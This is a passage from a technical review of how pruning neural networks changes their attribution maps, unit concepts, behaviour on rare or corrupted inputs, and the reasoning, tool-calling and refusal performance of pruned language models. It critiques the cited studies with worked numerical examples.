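The penalty restored most of the lost overlap and part of the lost precision. It also raised the cosine similarity to the original's maps from 0.790 to 0.920 after weight pruning, but this was almost guaranteed. For two maps scaled to length 1, the squared distance is 2 − 2 × the cosine similarity, so the penalty directly trains the network to increase the similarity. The rise in overlap is more informative because the penalty doesn't use the outlines.

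A network might learn to produce a good Grad-CAM map without using the right parts of the picture. Park and colleagues tested the Grad-CAM penalty on small networks that they had trained to copy the outputs of the large one. It also improved the maps from the three other methods, though by less than it improved the Grad-CAM maps. For LRP, the overlap rose from 79.60 to 82.46, compared with 85.29 for the large network.

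In the channel-pruning experiment, Park and colleagues chose the channels before any fine-tuning, so the networks with and without the penalty kept the same ones. Overlap was 79.98 or 88.34, depending on the fine-tuning. Most of the change in the maps therefore came from what the surviving channels learned afterwards, so it doesn't show that the score deleted something the original features required.

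### Light pruning and sharper maps

David Weber and colleagues reported in 2023 that moderate pruning removed noise from the Grad-CAM maps of a VGG-16, but heavy pruning made the maps worse. Suwal, Garg and colleagues point out in *Smaller is Better* (2025) that this work did not rigorously compare the maps numerically.

Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, measured sharpness in a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They pruned by magnitude in several rounds, resetting the remaining weights to their starting values each time. Accuracy was 84.2% for the full network and stayed between 83.1% and 85.6% with up to 70% of the weights removed.

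Suwal and colleagues used the Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 if every pixel has the same value and approaches 1 if a single pixel has all the value. For the kiosk's two inputs, it rises from 0 to 0.5 when the engineer deletes the holiday unit. They computed it for two kinds of map. Vanilla gradients are the gradients of the class score with respect to each pixel. Integrated gradients, which the circuit experiments also used, here blend the picture with a plain baseline, usually a black image.

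Pruning made both kinds of map more concentrated. The concentration peaked with about 10% of weights removed for vanilla gradients and about 20% for integrated gradients, then levelled off. According to the paper's abstract, aggressive pruning reduces this concentration, but the measured curves, as the paper describes them, show a plateau. The maps did look noisier again once half of the weights were removed.

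Pruning may not have caused the early gains. Removing a tenth of a network's weights and training it again from the start is close to training the full network a second time. Accuracy rose and fell by up to 2.5 points between pruning levels with no clear trend, so part of the difference in the maps may also be ordinary variation between runs.

Suwal and colleagues also examined what the ImageNette network had learned about parachutes. They used CRAFT, a method that cuts pictures of a class into patches and sorts the activations into a small set of "concepts". In the full network, the most important concept was brightly coloured canopies against a clear sky. With 10% or 20% of the weights removed, the concepts still centred on the parachute. From 30% onwards, parachute features appeared together with unrelated textures and water scenes, and at 70% most concepts other than the top one were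 mixed or irrelevant. Accuracy was highest, at 85.6%, with 30% of the weights removed. These results are suggestive, but they rest on visual inspection of one class.

Suwal and colleagues looked at the same question with lighter pruning, removing 10% to 20% of a VGG-16's weights in experiments on American and German traffic signs. They judged the pruned networks' maps much clearer, with a pedestrian's figure standing out from the background. But when they pruned after training, the Gini index, which measures how concentrated a map is, changed by no more than 0.01 on both datasets. When they pruned before training, it fell by as much as 0.25 on the American signs. They argued that the index doesn't capture a real improvement in quality. They may be right, since it doesn't depend on where in the picture the high values fall, but then the claim of clearer maps rests on selected examples.

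### Measuring faithfulness

Both groups measured faithfulness with a test called ROAD. It removes the pixels that the map ranks highest, fills the gaps with values estimated from the neighbouring pixels, and measures the network's accuracy after each step. If accuracy falls quickly, the map must have highlighted pixels that the network needed.

On the American traffic signs, accuracy fell faster for the pruned networks than for the unpruned one, except for a network pruned in whole channels before training. On ImageNette, the result depended on the kind of saliency map. Vanilla gradients improved most in faithfulness with about 20% of the weights removed. Integrated gradients did not improve up to 20% and improved most at 50% to 70%, where the maps looked noisiest and the parachute concepts had blurred. Clearer maps were therefore not consistently more faithful.

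Accuracy may also fall steeply because a network is sensitive to missing pixels, whichever ones are masked. Suppose masking the top-ranked fifth of the pixels lowers the original network's accuracy from 98% to 60% and the pruned network's from 95% to 40%, while masking a random fifth lowers them to 90% and 60%. The pruned network loses more accuracy when its top-ranked pixels are masked, but that is only 20 points more than it loses with random masking, compared with 30 points for the original. A fair comparison therefore needs a random-masking baseline for each network.

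In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026) removed up to 16 whole attention layers from five language models with four to eight billion weights, starting with the layers whose output was most similar to their input. They then scored the words in the prompt with LIME and Kernel SHAP, two methods that measure how changes to the input affect the answer. With one layer removed, the highest-scoring words were usually almost the same as before, and the overlap generally shrank as more layers were removed.

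Tropeano and colleagues then deleted the highest-scoring words from the prompt and measured how far the model's confidence in its answer fell. On a set of yes-or-no questions, removing one layer from Llama-3 changed its accuracy only from 82.1% to 82.0%, but the average fall in confidence shrank from 0.384 to 0.088. With four layers removed, the average fall was 0.342, close to its original value. This reversal makes it hard to interpret the results as a steady change in what the model relies on. Tropeano and colleagues note that the measure depends on confidence, so it can change when the model becomes more or less sure of the same answer.

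In the same models, the agreement between the highest-scoring words and the words human annotators had marked as relevant stayed broadly stable. Accuracy and agreement with the annotators could therefore hold steady while the measured faithfulness of the explanations rose and fell.

Suwal and colleagues describe a more extreme case, a 2024 experiment in which Hanxiao Tan deleted the neurons that seemed least important and did not fine-tune the network. The predictions stayed the same, but the explanations produced by attribution methods could still collapse. The network may have lost part of its evidence but kept enough to stay on the same side of the threshold, as in the kiosk example. Or the attribution methods may have failed on the pruned network. We can't tell which happened from the unchanged predictions.

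### What single units respond to

In *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks* (2019), Frankle and Bau labelled each unit of a ResNet-50 with the concepts it responds to. They considered that pruning might make the network easier to interpret, by removing superfluous weights that obscure a simpler function, or harder to interpret, by forcing the network to compress its concepts together. They also considered that it might make no difference.

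Network dissection uses a set of pictures in which people have marked colours, textures, objects and scenes. For each unit, it finds the places where the unit's activation is in its highest 0.5% and compares them with the areas marked for each concept. A unit counts as interpretable if the overlap with a concept is more than 5% of the total area the two cover. This standard is lenient, because two areas of equal size need to share only slightly less than a tenth of their surface.

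Frankle and Bau pruned by magnitude, removing a fifth of the remaining weights each round and resetting the rest to their values from early in training. The number of interpretable units among the 2,048 they examined stayed the same until about 17% of the weights remained, then declined gradually. Accuracy began to fall at the same point. They concluded that weights unnecessary for accuracy are also unnecessary for interpretability. Pruning also did not make the network more interpretable, which is evidence against the idea that it reveals a simpler underlying function.

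The number of interpretable units can stay stable while many individual units change what they detect. With 89% of the weights removed, nearly 80% of the originally interpretable units were still interpretable, and about 70% of those still responded to the same concept, so about 56% of the original interpretable units kept their concept. That is a lot of agreement for a network that was retrained almost from the start after each round of pruning. It means that the surviving weights and their early values largely determined what each unit would detect. Frankle and Bau suspected that ordinary fine-tuning, which leaves a network less room to change, might preserve more of the original units or might prevent useful new ones from forming.

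A later experiment raises doubts about the labels. Khan, Oikarinen and Weng (2023), in *Concept-Monitor*, pruned a ResNet-18 in eight stages, each time removing 40% of the weights and resetting the others to their random starting values. They labelled the units after each reset, before any retraining. The number of interpretable units still rose from stage to stage, although the stages differed only in which weights were zero. Most of the new labels were simple ones such as colours.

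Khan and colleagues took this as a sign that the mask itself stores some of what the network learned, which is plausible because the mask came from a trained network. The result also shows that a unit can be given a label in a network that can't yet do its task.

In *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis with Explainability Methods*, Ghosh and Batmanghelich (2023) tried to connect human-named concepts to answers. They pruned a ResNet that identifies bird species and an Inception network that classifies skin lesions, removing 10% of the weights in each of 15 rounds. After each round, they trained a simple classifier to predict the answer from the concepts detected in the network's internal activations. They used the concepts with the largest weights in this classifier as the explanation.

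For the house sparrow, the top three concepts in the full network were a grey breast, black upper parts and brown as the main colour. After pruning left 23% of the weights, they were a grey breast, a notched tail and a cone-shaped bill. For malignant lesions, the classifier for the full network relied on three clinically relevant signs, while the one for the pruned network included a "typical pigment network", which isn't relevant to malignancy. After pruning, Grad-CAM maps for a blackbird spread from the bird's body into the background.

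Ghosh and Batmanghelich suggested that these changes might explain the pruned networks' worse performance. But bird accuracy had fallen from 84.8% to 48% with about 28% of the weights left, so the comparison is between a good classifier and a poor one. The top-three lists are also unstable because many of the bird concepts are near-duplicates, such as a grey belly, a grey breast and grey underparts. A small change in the activations can shift the simple classifier's weight from one to another. Only one of the top three concepts for malignant lesions was still in the list after a single round of pruning.

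When the pruned bird network was down to 48% accuracy, the simple classifier reading its activations still got 66% right. This suggests that much of the information needed to tell the species apart was still inside the network, but its last layers no longer made good use of it.

### Comparisons with a Taylor score

All of the weight-pruning experiments above ranked weights by magnitude. In *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*, Khalid, Saleem and colleagues (2026) compared magnitude and random pruning with GraSP and SNIP, which has the same formula as the first-order Taylor score. They tested a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-121 on chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions, removing up to 95% of the weights.

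They took the fifth of each Grad-CAM map with the highest values, then divided the area shared by the pruned and original networks' top fifths by the total area the two covered. Two random maps would score about 0.11, because their top fifths would share 4% of the picture and together cover 36%. If half of each map's top fifth overlapped with the other's, the score would be 0.33.

When magnitude pruning removed a small share of the weights, the maps stayed almost the same as the original's. At high sparsity, its maps and accuracy both collapsed. SNIP's maps changed gradually and were the closest to the original's at extreme sparsity. GraSP's maps changed immediately and then stayed fairly stable. Random pruning destroyed the maps early on.

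SNIP's advantage at 95% could come entirely from training after pruning, so these results don't show that Taylor scores are better than magnitude at finding what a network relies on. Khalid and colleagues computed the SNIP and GraSP scores on a network trained on ImageNet, pruned it, and then trained it on the medical task. They applied magnitude and random pruning to the network already trained on the medical task and did not retrain it.

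The comparison between magnitude and random pruning is fairer because neither network was retrained. Deleting a modest number of the smallest weights left the network using the same parts of the picture, while deleting the same number at random did not. Some of this difference may come from how many weights each method removed from each layer, as in the earlier shuffling experiments. Even so, this is the most direct evidence from attribution maps that the lowest-ranked weights include ones the trained network made little use of.

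To test whether the maps were faithful, Khalid and colleagues covered the highest-ranked regions of a picture step by step and measured the relative fall in the network's confidence. SNIP and GraSP networks did about equally well on this test at every sparsity, even as their accuracy declined. GraSP is the clearest case where the maps differ from the original network's but still mark regions that matter for the pruned networks' own predictions.

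Khalid and colleagues attribute the collapse under heavy magnitude pruning to vanishing gradients. In the ResNet-50 for X-rays, 29% of the gradients that Grad-CAM uses were close to zero before pruning, and all of them were after 95% of the weights were removed. Vanishing gradients may not fully explain the collapse, because each map is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so shrinking all the gradients by the same factor would leave the map unchanged. The pattern across channels must also have changed, or the gradients must have become too small to produce a map at all.

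None of these comparisons used Optimal Brain Damage scores for pruning. Curvature-based scores predict the effect of deletion better than magnitude does in many tests, so the maps might stay similar under somewhat heavier pruning with those scores, but that is a guess.

### How far to trust the maps

The reliability of attribution maps is disputed. In their traffic-sign work, Suwal and colleagues say that LIME and SHAP are unreliable for inputs as large as images, and that gradient-based maps are sensitive to their settings and often fail standard tests. Park and colleagues say there is no commonly agreed way to measure how much two maps differ, so they used several.

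Integrated gradients multiply each pixel's average gradient by the difference between the pixel and the baseline, so with a black baseline, black pixels get exactly zero. This happens even if the network recognises a traffic sign by the black figure on it.

Like LRP, Grad-CAM can give different results for two networks that compute the same function. Suppose one channel's activations are higher by 5 at every position in the second network, and a constant in the next layer cancels the difference. The two networks have the same scores and gradients for every picture, but Grad-CAM multiplies the channel's activations by its weight, so the second network's map is higher everywhere if the weight is positive. Retraining after pruning can easily cause shifts of this kind. Vanilla and integrated gradients give the same results for networks that compute the same function.

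None of the studies above reports how similar the maps of two full networks are when the networks start from different random weights. Such networks may reach the same accuracy and still have different maps. If the cosine similarity between their maps were typically 0.8, the 0.790 that Park and colleagues measured would mean that pruning changed the maps about as much as a new training run does. If it were typically 0.95, pruning would have changed them much more than a new training run does. Frankle and Bau trained three networks from different starting points, but they compared each pruned network only with its own original.

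Attribution maps suit such a comparison because two maps of the same picture line up pixel by pixel, so no units have to be matched first. Park and colleagues' pruned network would need another control, a full network given the same amount of extra training. The 16 rounds of fine-tuning added up to 480 passes through the data, almost twice the 250 passes of the original training, and that much more training might have changed a full network's maps too.

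The experiments on medical images come closest to providing a baseline. The SNIP network with only 5% of its weights removed is almost a full network trained separately on the task from the same ImageNet weights as the original. The overlap between its maps and the original's would therefore mostly reflect the difference between two training runs, and the overlap with 95% of the weights removed could be compared with it.

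## Do pruned networks behave like the originals on every kind of input?

A pruned network can match the original's average accuracy and still answer some inputs differently. These inputs are often rare or unusual, partly because of how engineers compute pruning scores.

### Rare cases in an average

Most pruning scores are averages of a chosen loss over a chosen set of examples. Suppose that deleting weight A raises the loss by 5 on one example in 1,000 and changes nothing on the others, while deleting weight B raises it by 0.01 on every example. The average rise is 5/1,000 = 0.005 for A and 0.01 for B, so an engineer would delete A first. With the usual loss for classifiers, a rise of 5 cuts the probability of the right answer from 90% to 0.6%, while a rise of 0.01 cuts it only to 89.1%.

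A network could have 1,000 weights like A, each affecting a different kind of example. Each would rank below B, yet deleting all of them would raise the loss by 5 on every example. Mozer and Smolensky's exception unit also scored low because the case it handled made up one input in sixteen.

Squaring before or after averaging can change whether A or B ranks higher. If a score squares the change on each example before averaging, A gets 0.025 and B gets 0.0001. The 2019 Taylor score averages the changes over a batch before squaring. With batches of 100, one batch in ten contains A's example. The average change in that batch is 0.05, which squares to 0.0025, so A's mean score over all batches is 0.00025 and A still ranks above B. With batches of 1,000, A's score falls to 0.005² = 0.000025 and B ranks higher.

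A small sample may contain no example of the rare case. *Think Before You Prune* (2025) computes the scores from 128 randomly chosen pieces of text, a common practice for language models. If one piece in 1,000 contains A's case, a sample of 128 has an 88% chance of containing none. A score computed from such a sample would give A no credit.

Magnitude pruning scores weights without running any examples, but the scores still depend on the training data. With weight decay, each weight ends up with a size proportional to its average gradient over the training set. If a weight matters for only one example in 1,000, its average gradient is a thousandth of its gradient on that example, so the weight tends to be small.

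### Images that pruned networks get wrong

In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) looked for changes that overall accuracy hides. They trained 30 copies of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet at each of several sparsities, gradually removing the smallest weights during training. For each of the 1,000 classes, they tested whether accuracy had changed significantly more or less than overall accuracy. They also counted the test images for which the most common answer differed between the 30 pruned networks and 30 unpruned ones. For comparison, they quantized unpruned networks, storing the weights with fewer digits but deleting none.

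| Network | Accuracy (%) | Classes with a significant shift | Images with a changed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 76.68 | – | – |
| 30% of weights removed | 76.46 | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% removed | 75.87 | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% removed | 75.02 | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% removed | 72.60 | 637 | 5,136 |
| 16-bit weights | 76.65 | 58 | 2,019 |
| 8-bit weights, fixed-point | 76.46 | 119 | 2,093 |

At 90% sparsity, accuracy fell by about four points, but pruning changed the answer for a tenth of the 50,000 test images. Among the classes with a significant shift, those that lost accuracy lost much more on average than the others gained.

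The results for light pruning are weaker than they look. With a 5% threshold, about 50 of the 1,000 classes would pass the test by chance, not far below the 68 that did. Rounding weights to 16 bits hardly alters a network, yet it came with 2,019 changed answers, so a count of about 2,000 probably reflects ordinary disagreement between groups of networks. Only the counts at 70% and 90% pruning are clearly higher.

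The full networks also did poorly on the images with changed answers, getting about 40% of them right, compared with 77% of all test images. Part of this gap comes from how the images were selected, because when two groups of networks give different answers, at least one must be wrong. Hooker and colleagues also asked 85 people to describe a sample of 1,230 images. People judged the official label wrong or inadequate for 20% of the images with changed answers and 9% of the others. They said that 44% of the images with changed answers required a fine distinction between similar classes, such as two kinds of crab, compared with 9% of the others. So the pruned networks lost some real skill at fine distinctions and some agreement with doubtful labels.

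### Blond men and blond women

In a follow-up, *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) trained a ResNet-18 to predict whether a celebrity in a photograph had blond hair. Blond women made up 14% of the training set and blond men 0.85%. Magnitude pruning to 95% sparsity lowered accuracy only from 94.73% to 93.39%. But the rate at which the network wrongly classified people as blond rose, in relative terms, by 50% for men and only 6% for women. Hooker and colleagues concluded that compression sacrifices performance on rare groups to preserve the average.

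Their own figures are more mixed. Pruning raised the rate at which the network wrongly called non-blond men blond from 0.93% to about 1.4%, and the rate for non-blond women from 4.12% to about 4.4%. But non-blond men are not rare in the dataset. The rare group is blond men, and the full network already called 62.7% of them not blond, which pruning raised to about 68%. For blond women this error rose from 19.1% to about 27%, a larger increase in both absolute and relative terms. The full network had learned little about blond men to begin with, so pruning had less to remove.

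### Noise, blur and weather

Pruned networks also do worse than the originals on pictures that differ from the training data. At 90% sparsity, the ImageNet networks of the 2019 study lost 40% of the full networks' accuracy on pictures with one kind of added noise, but only 8% on pictures with altered brightness.

In *Lost in Pruning*, Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues (2021) measured how much of a network they could remove before its error rose by more than half a percentage point. They pruned in rounds and retrained fully after each one. In some networks they removed the smallest weights, and in others they scored each weight by multiplying it by its input's activation, much as Wanda does. The table shows the share of weights that magnitude pruning could remove, for ordinary test images and on average for versions corrupted by noise, blur and similar changes.

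| Network | Ordinary images (%) | Corrupted images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 84.9 | 66.7 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 98.0 | 80.9 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 98.0 | 95.7 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 85.8 | 63.6 |

For some kinds of noise, almost none of the ResNet-20's weights could be removed without losing accuracy. The VGG-16 and the wide ResNet appear to have the same proportion of superfluous weights on ordinary images, but on corrupted images the VGG-16 needs several times as many weights. The number of superfluous weights therefore depends on both the network and the inputs.

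These experiments also tested a full network trained separately from the same kind of start, a baseline that the comparisons of attribution maps lacked. Liebenwein and colleagues kept the tenth of each picture's pixels that mattered most to the original network and blanked out the rest. Networks pruned from the original could still classify these pictures confidently, but the separately trained network could not. Pruned networks also agreed with their original on noisy pictures more often than the separate network did. Pruned networks thus behave more like their original than a separately trained network does, even though they fail at lower levels of noise than the original.

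When Liebenwein and colleagues added corrupted pictures to the training and retraining data, they could again remove about 85% of the ResNet-20's weights, although some corruptions left out of training still caused problems. The remaining weights could therefore produce the more robust behaviour, but retraining on clean pictures did not train them to do so.

### The text used to score a language model

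SparseGPT and Wanda compute their scores from a sample of text called calibration data, and changing the text can reverse a ranking. Suppose a weight of 0.5 has an input of size 2 on web pages and 12 on mathematics, while a weight of 1 in the same row has an input of size 4 on both. Wanda scores the first weight 1 and the second 4 on web pages, but scores them 6 and 4 on mathematics.

*On the Impact of Calibration Data in Post-training Quantization and Pruning* (2023) found that the choice of calibration text can substantially change how well a compressed model does its tasks. *Is C4 Dataset Optimal for Pruning?* (2024) found, across nine tasks, that a task's own data did not reliably beat general text. C4, a large collection of web pages that engineers commonly use, was not the best choice either. *On the Limitations of Language Targeted Pruning* (2024) found that scoring with text in a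 given language mainly preserved perplexity in that language, and did not necessarily preserve performance on tasks.

In experiments with three pruning methods, *Revisiting Large Language Model Pruning using Neuron Semantic Attribution* (2025) found that accuracy on judging sentiment and answering questions depended heavily on the text used to calibrate pruning, while accuracy on judging whether two sentences mean the same thing did not. Oddly, *NIRVANA* (2025) found that, of the calibration samples it compared, incoherent, fantasy-like text gave the best pruned model on every evaluation.

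Other results suggest that the choice of text matters only up to a point. *GRASPrune* (2026) learns which larger structures of a model to keep, and its average task accuracy was between 59.4% and 62.1% whichever of three text collections it learned from. In its separate scaling step, changing the text moved perplexity on one collection from 14.9 to 48.2 but changed average accuracy by less than three points. Perplexity seems to improve when the scoring text resembles the test text, so it exaggerates how much the choice of text matters in use.

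For models that write out long reasoning, however, the text used for scoring can determine whether the pruned model works at all. *Reasoning Models Can be Accurately Pruned Via Chain-of-Thought Reconstruction* (2025) pruned such models with SparseGPT. With C4 as the scoring text, a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights solved none of the problems in the AIME-25 mathematics competition after losing 40% of its weights. Scoring on the models' own reasoning preserved much more accuracy. *OBC-Prune* (2026) chose its scoring text based on the outcome of the reasoning, which delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. In the smallest model it tested, the alternatives failed between 60% and 70% sparsity, while its own version lasted until 80%, though that version was only about 6% accurate at 70%.

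### Small weights and harder tasks

Yin, Jaiswal and colleagues argued in *Junk DNA Hypothesis* (2023) that the smallest weights of a language model hold knowledge it needs for difficult tasks. They pruned Vicuna-7B, a chat model, by magnitude and varied the difficulty of one task at a time. For example, they changed how much text the model was given to find an answer in, or gave it none, so that it had to recall the fact. They could remove 10% to 15% of the weights without much loss on the easier versions, but performance on the harder ones fell after less pruning. On an exam-style test, the model could lose up to 14% of its weights with no drop in accuracy when the prompt included five worked examples, but not when it included none.

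SparseGPT and Wanda showed the same pattern, improving on magnitude pruning mostly on the easy tasks. Their better scores therefore mainly preserved what the model already did well.

Yin and colleagues measured damage as the drop in accuracy divided by the full model's accuracy, which may explain part of the pattern. They treated questions with four options as harder than questions with two. Suppose a model gets 80% right with two options and 60% with four, and pruning reduces it to guessing in both cases. Accuracy falls to 50% and 25%, which are relative drops of 38% and 58%. The four-option task looks more fragile, although the pruned model does no better than chance on either. This objection doesn't apply to the experiments that varied the length of the text.

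They also tested whether training could replace the small weights in RoBERTa, an older language model. Deleting the small weights and then fine-tuning on a task gave worse results than keeping them, even when the deleted weights could grow back during fine-tuning. By contrast, freezing 90% of the small weights at their original values did not hurt performance on the simpler tasks, so the values mattered more than the ability to adjust them. This is among the better evidence that low-ranked weights can store something, because fine-tuning did not make up for their loss.

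### Reasoning that doesn't stop

Recent work measures both how well pruned language models predict text and how they behave. In *To Reason but Not to Stop*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) pruned reasoning models of up to 14 billion weights, mostly with SparseGPT and some with Wanda. They gave pruned versions of a 7-billion-weight model the mathematics problems that the full model had solved.

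| Outcome | 50% of weights removed | 60% removed |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 91.7% | 77.8% |
| Wrong answer | 4.5% | 5.4% |
| No answer within 16,384 tokens | 3.8% | 16.8% |

Nearly all of the extra failures were attempts that the model never finished. In 41% of the unfinished attempts at 60% sparsity, the right answer had already appeared in the reasoning, typically about an eighth of the way through, but the model kept writing, often repeating earlier paragraphs. Quadrupling the length limit let more attempts finish at moderate sparsity but hardly improved accuracy.

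Because the marker that ends the reasoning occurs only once in thousands of tokens, pruning could have deleted the weights behind it, as in the case of weight A. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by giving the pruned models the full model's reasoning up to the point where the full model had stopped. On the competition problems, the 7-billion-weight model still gave the end marker a probability of 0.957 at 60% sparsity, but only 0.036 at 70%. At moderate sparsity, then, the model could still end its reasoning, but pruning had made it more inclined to repeat itself at each turn, so it seldom reached a point where stopping was the obvious next step.

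They then added a fixed pattern to the model's activations that pushed it towards finishing its attempts. Without changing any weights, this raised average accuracy by 1.3 to 3.7 points at every setting in their main comparison. For the 14-billion-weight model at 60% sparsity, accuracy on one set of problems rose from 67.6% to 72.5%, compared with 88.4% for the full model. The pruned model therefore still had some of the ability it seemed to have lost, but not all of it. The high accuracy among finished attempts may also overstate the pruned models' ability, because the problems they finished were probably easier. *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models* cautions that in tests like these, a pruned model can reach a right answer through degraded reasoning.

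### Tool calls, facts and refusals

In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) removed whole blocks from four language models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion weights. Like Tropeano and colleagues, they first removed the parts whose output was most similar to their input, rather than using magnitude or a Taylor score.

Removing two of the sixteen blocks of a Llama model left it unable to call outside programs with the right name and arguments, and cut its score on school mathematics to 7% of the original. Its accuracy on a general knowledge test with four options per question fell from 32% to about 24%, which is what guessing would give, although this is still 76% of the original score. In all four models, scores on tool calls and mathematics fell to 7% of the original or less. Pruning also reduced the share of unsafe requests the models refused, from between 66% and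 97% to between 29% and 51%.

Dhoka and colleagues computed the scores on 126 examples, 21 for each of six kinds of task, including tool calls, mathematics and refusals. The models lost these skills even though the scores were averaged over examples of them, so the loss can't simply be blamed on the choice of examples. A likelier cause is the score itself. It measures how far a block changes the direction of the running total but not how later blocks use that change, and even a small change can be needed to put a bracket in the right place.

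Retraining restored much of the lost performance. After a short run, the Llama model recovered 88% of its original score on tool calls but only 38% on mathematics. A run four and a half times as long raised the mathematics figure to 58%. The retraining data closely resembled the tests, so Dhoka and colleagues warn that the recovery may be smaller on other tasks of the same kind.

### A guarantee for every input

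Tests cover only the inputs someone thought to try. In *Closed-Form Robustness Bounds for Second-Order Pruning of Neural Controller Policies*, Shamrai (2025) derives a limit that holds for every input to a network that controls a machine by taking in its state and outputting an action. Shamrai calls the pruning score Optimal Brain Damage, but the formula, w²/(2[H⁻¹]), is the OBS score for one layer's output.

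The derivation follows the change through the network. A layer can stretch a vector by at most a fixed factor, called its spectral norm, and ReLU-type activation functions never increase the distance between two vectors. If pruning changes one layer's weights by a table with norm δ, the action can move by at most δ times the size of the layer's input times the norms of all the later layers. The size of that input is limited in turn by the state and the norms of the earlier layers. With no constant terms, the limit is

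δ × (size of the state) × (product of the other layers' norms)

If the state has size 1 and pruning changes one of three layers of norm 2 by 0.1, the action moves by at most 0.1 × 1 × 2 × 2 = 0.4. With ten such layers the limit is 51.2, which would be too loose to be useful for most machines. The limit also covers only a single action, and small errors in a controller can build up over many steps.

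When several layers are pruned, Shamrai adds up the limits for each layer, using the layers' norms from before pruning. This step has a gap, because deleting weights can increase a layer's norm. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) has a norm of 1.41, and deleting the −1 raises it to 1.62. Using the larger of each layer's norms before and after pruning would repair the argument.

The limit does not depend on the pruning score. Any two ways of pruning a layer that change it by the same norm have the same guarantee, so this result does not show whether the OBS score picked the right weights.

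### What the deleted weights were doing

Some deleted weights may have held the behaviour the network lost, as with weight A and probably the small weights in RoBERTa. But an answer can also change because the network's total was close to the cutoff. Suppose the kiosk owner's network outputs "order extra stock" when its total is above 30, and one unit adds 2 to the total every day. Deleting the unit changes the answer only on days when the total was between 30 and 32. Those days look like a special group that the unit affected, although it added the same amount on all the others.

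The close-call explanation fits the lightly pruned ImageNet networks, where rounding the weights changed about as many answers as deleting 30% of them. It also fits the human study, since images with two plausible labels are close calls almost by definition. It fits the tool calls less well, because a network that lost the skill entirely was not making close calls on every example.

An engineer could tell the two explanations apart by recomputing the scores on only the inputs whose answers changed. Weight A's score would rise from 0.005 to 5, while the kiosk unit's contribution would still be 2, as on every other day. The image experiments ranked weights by magnitude or by weight times activation, and the reasoning experiments used SparseGPT or Wanda, so none of them scored weights by their effect on the network's own loss. Scores like OBD and first-order Taylor suit this test because an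 engineer can compute them for any chosen group of inputs.
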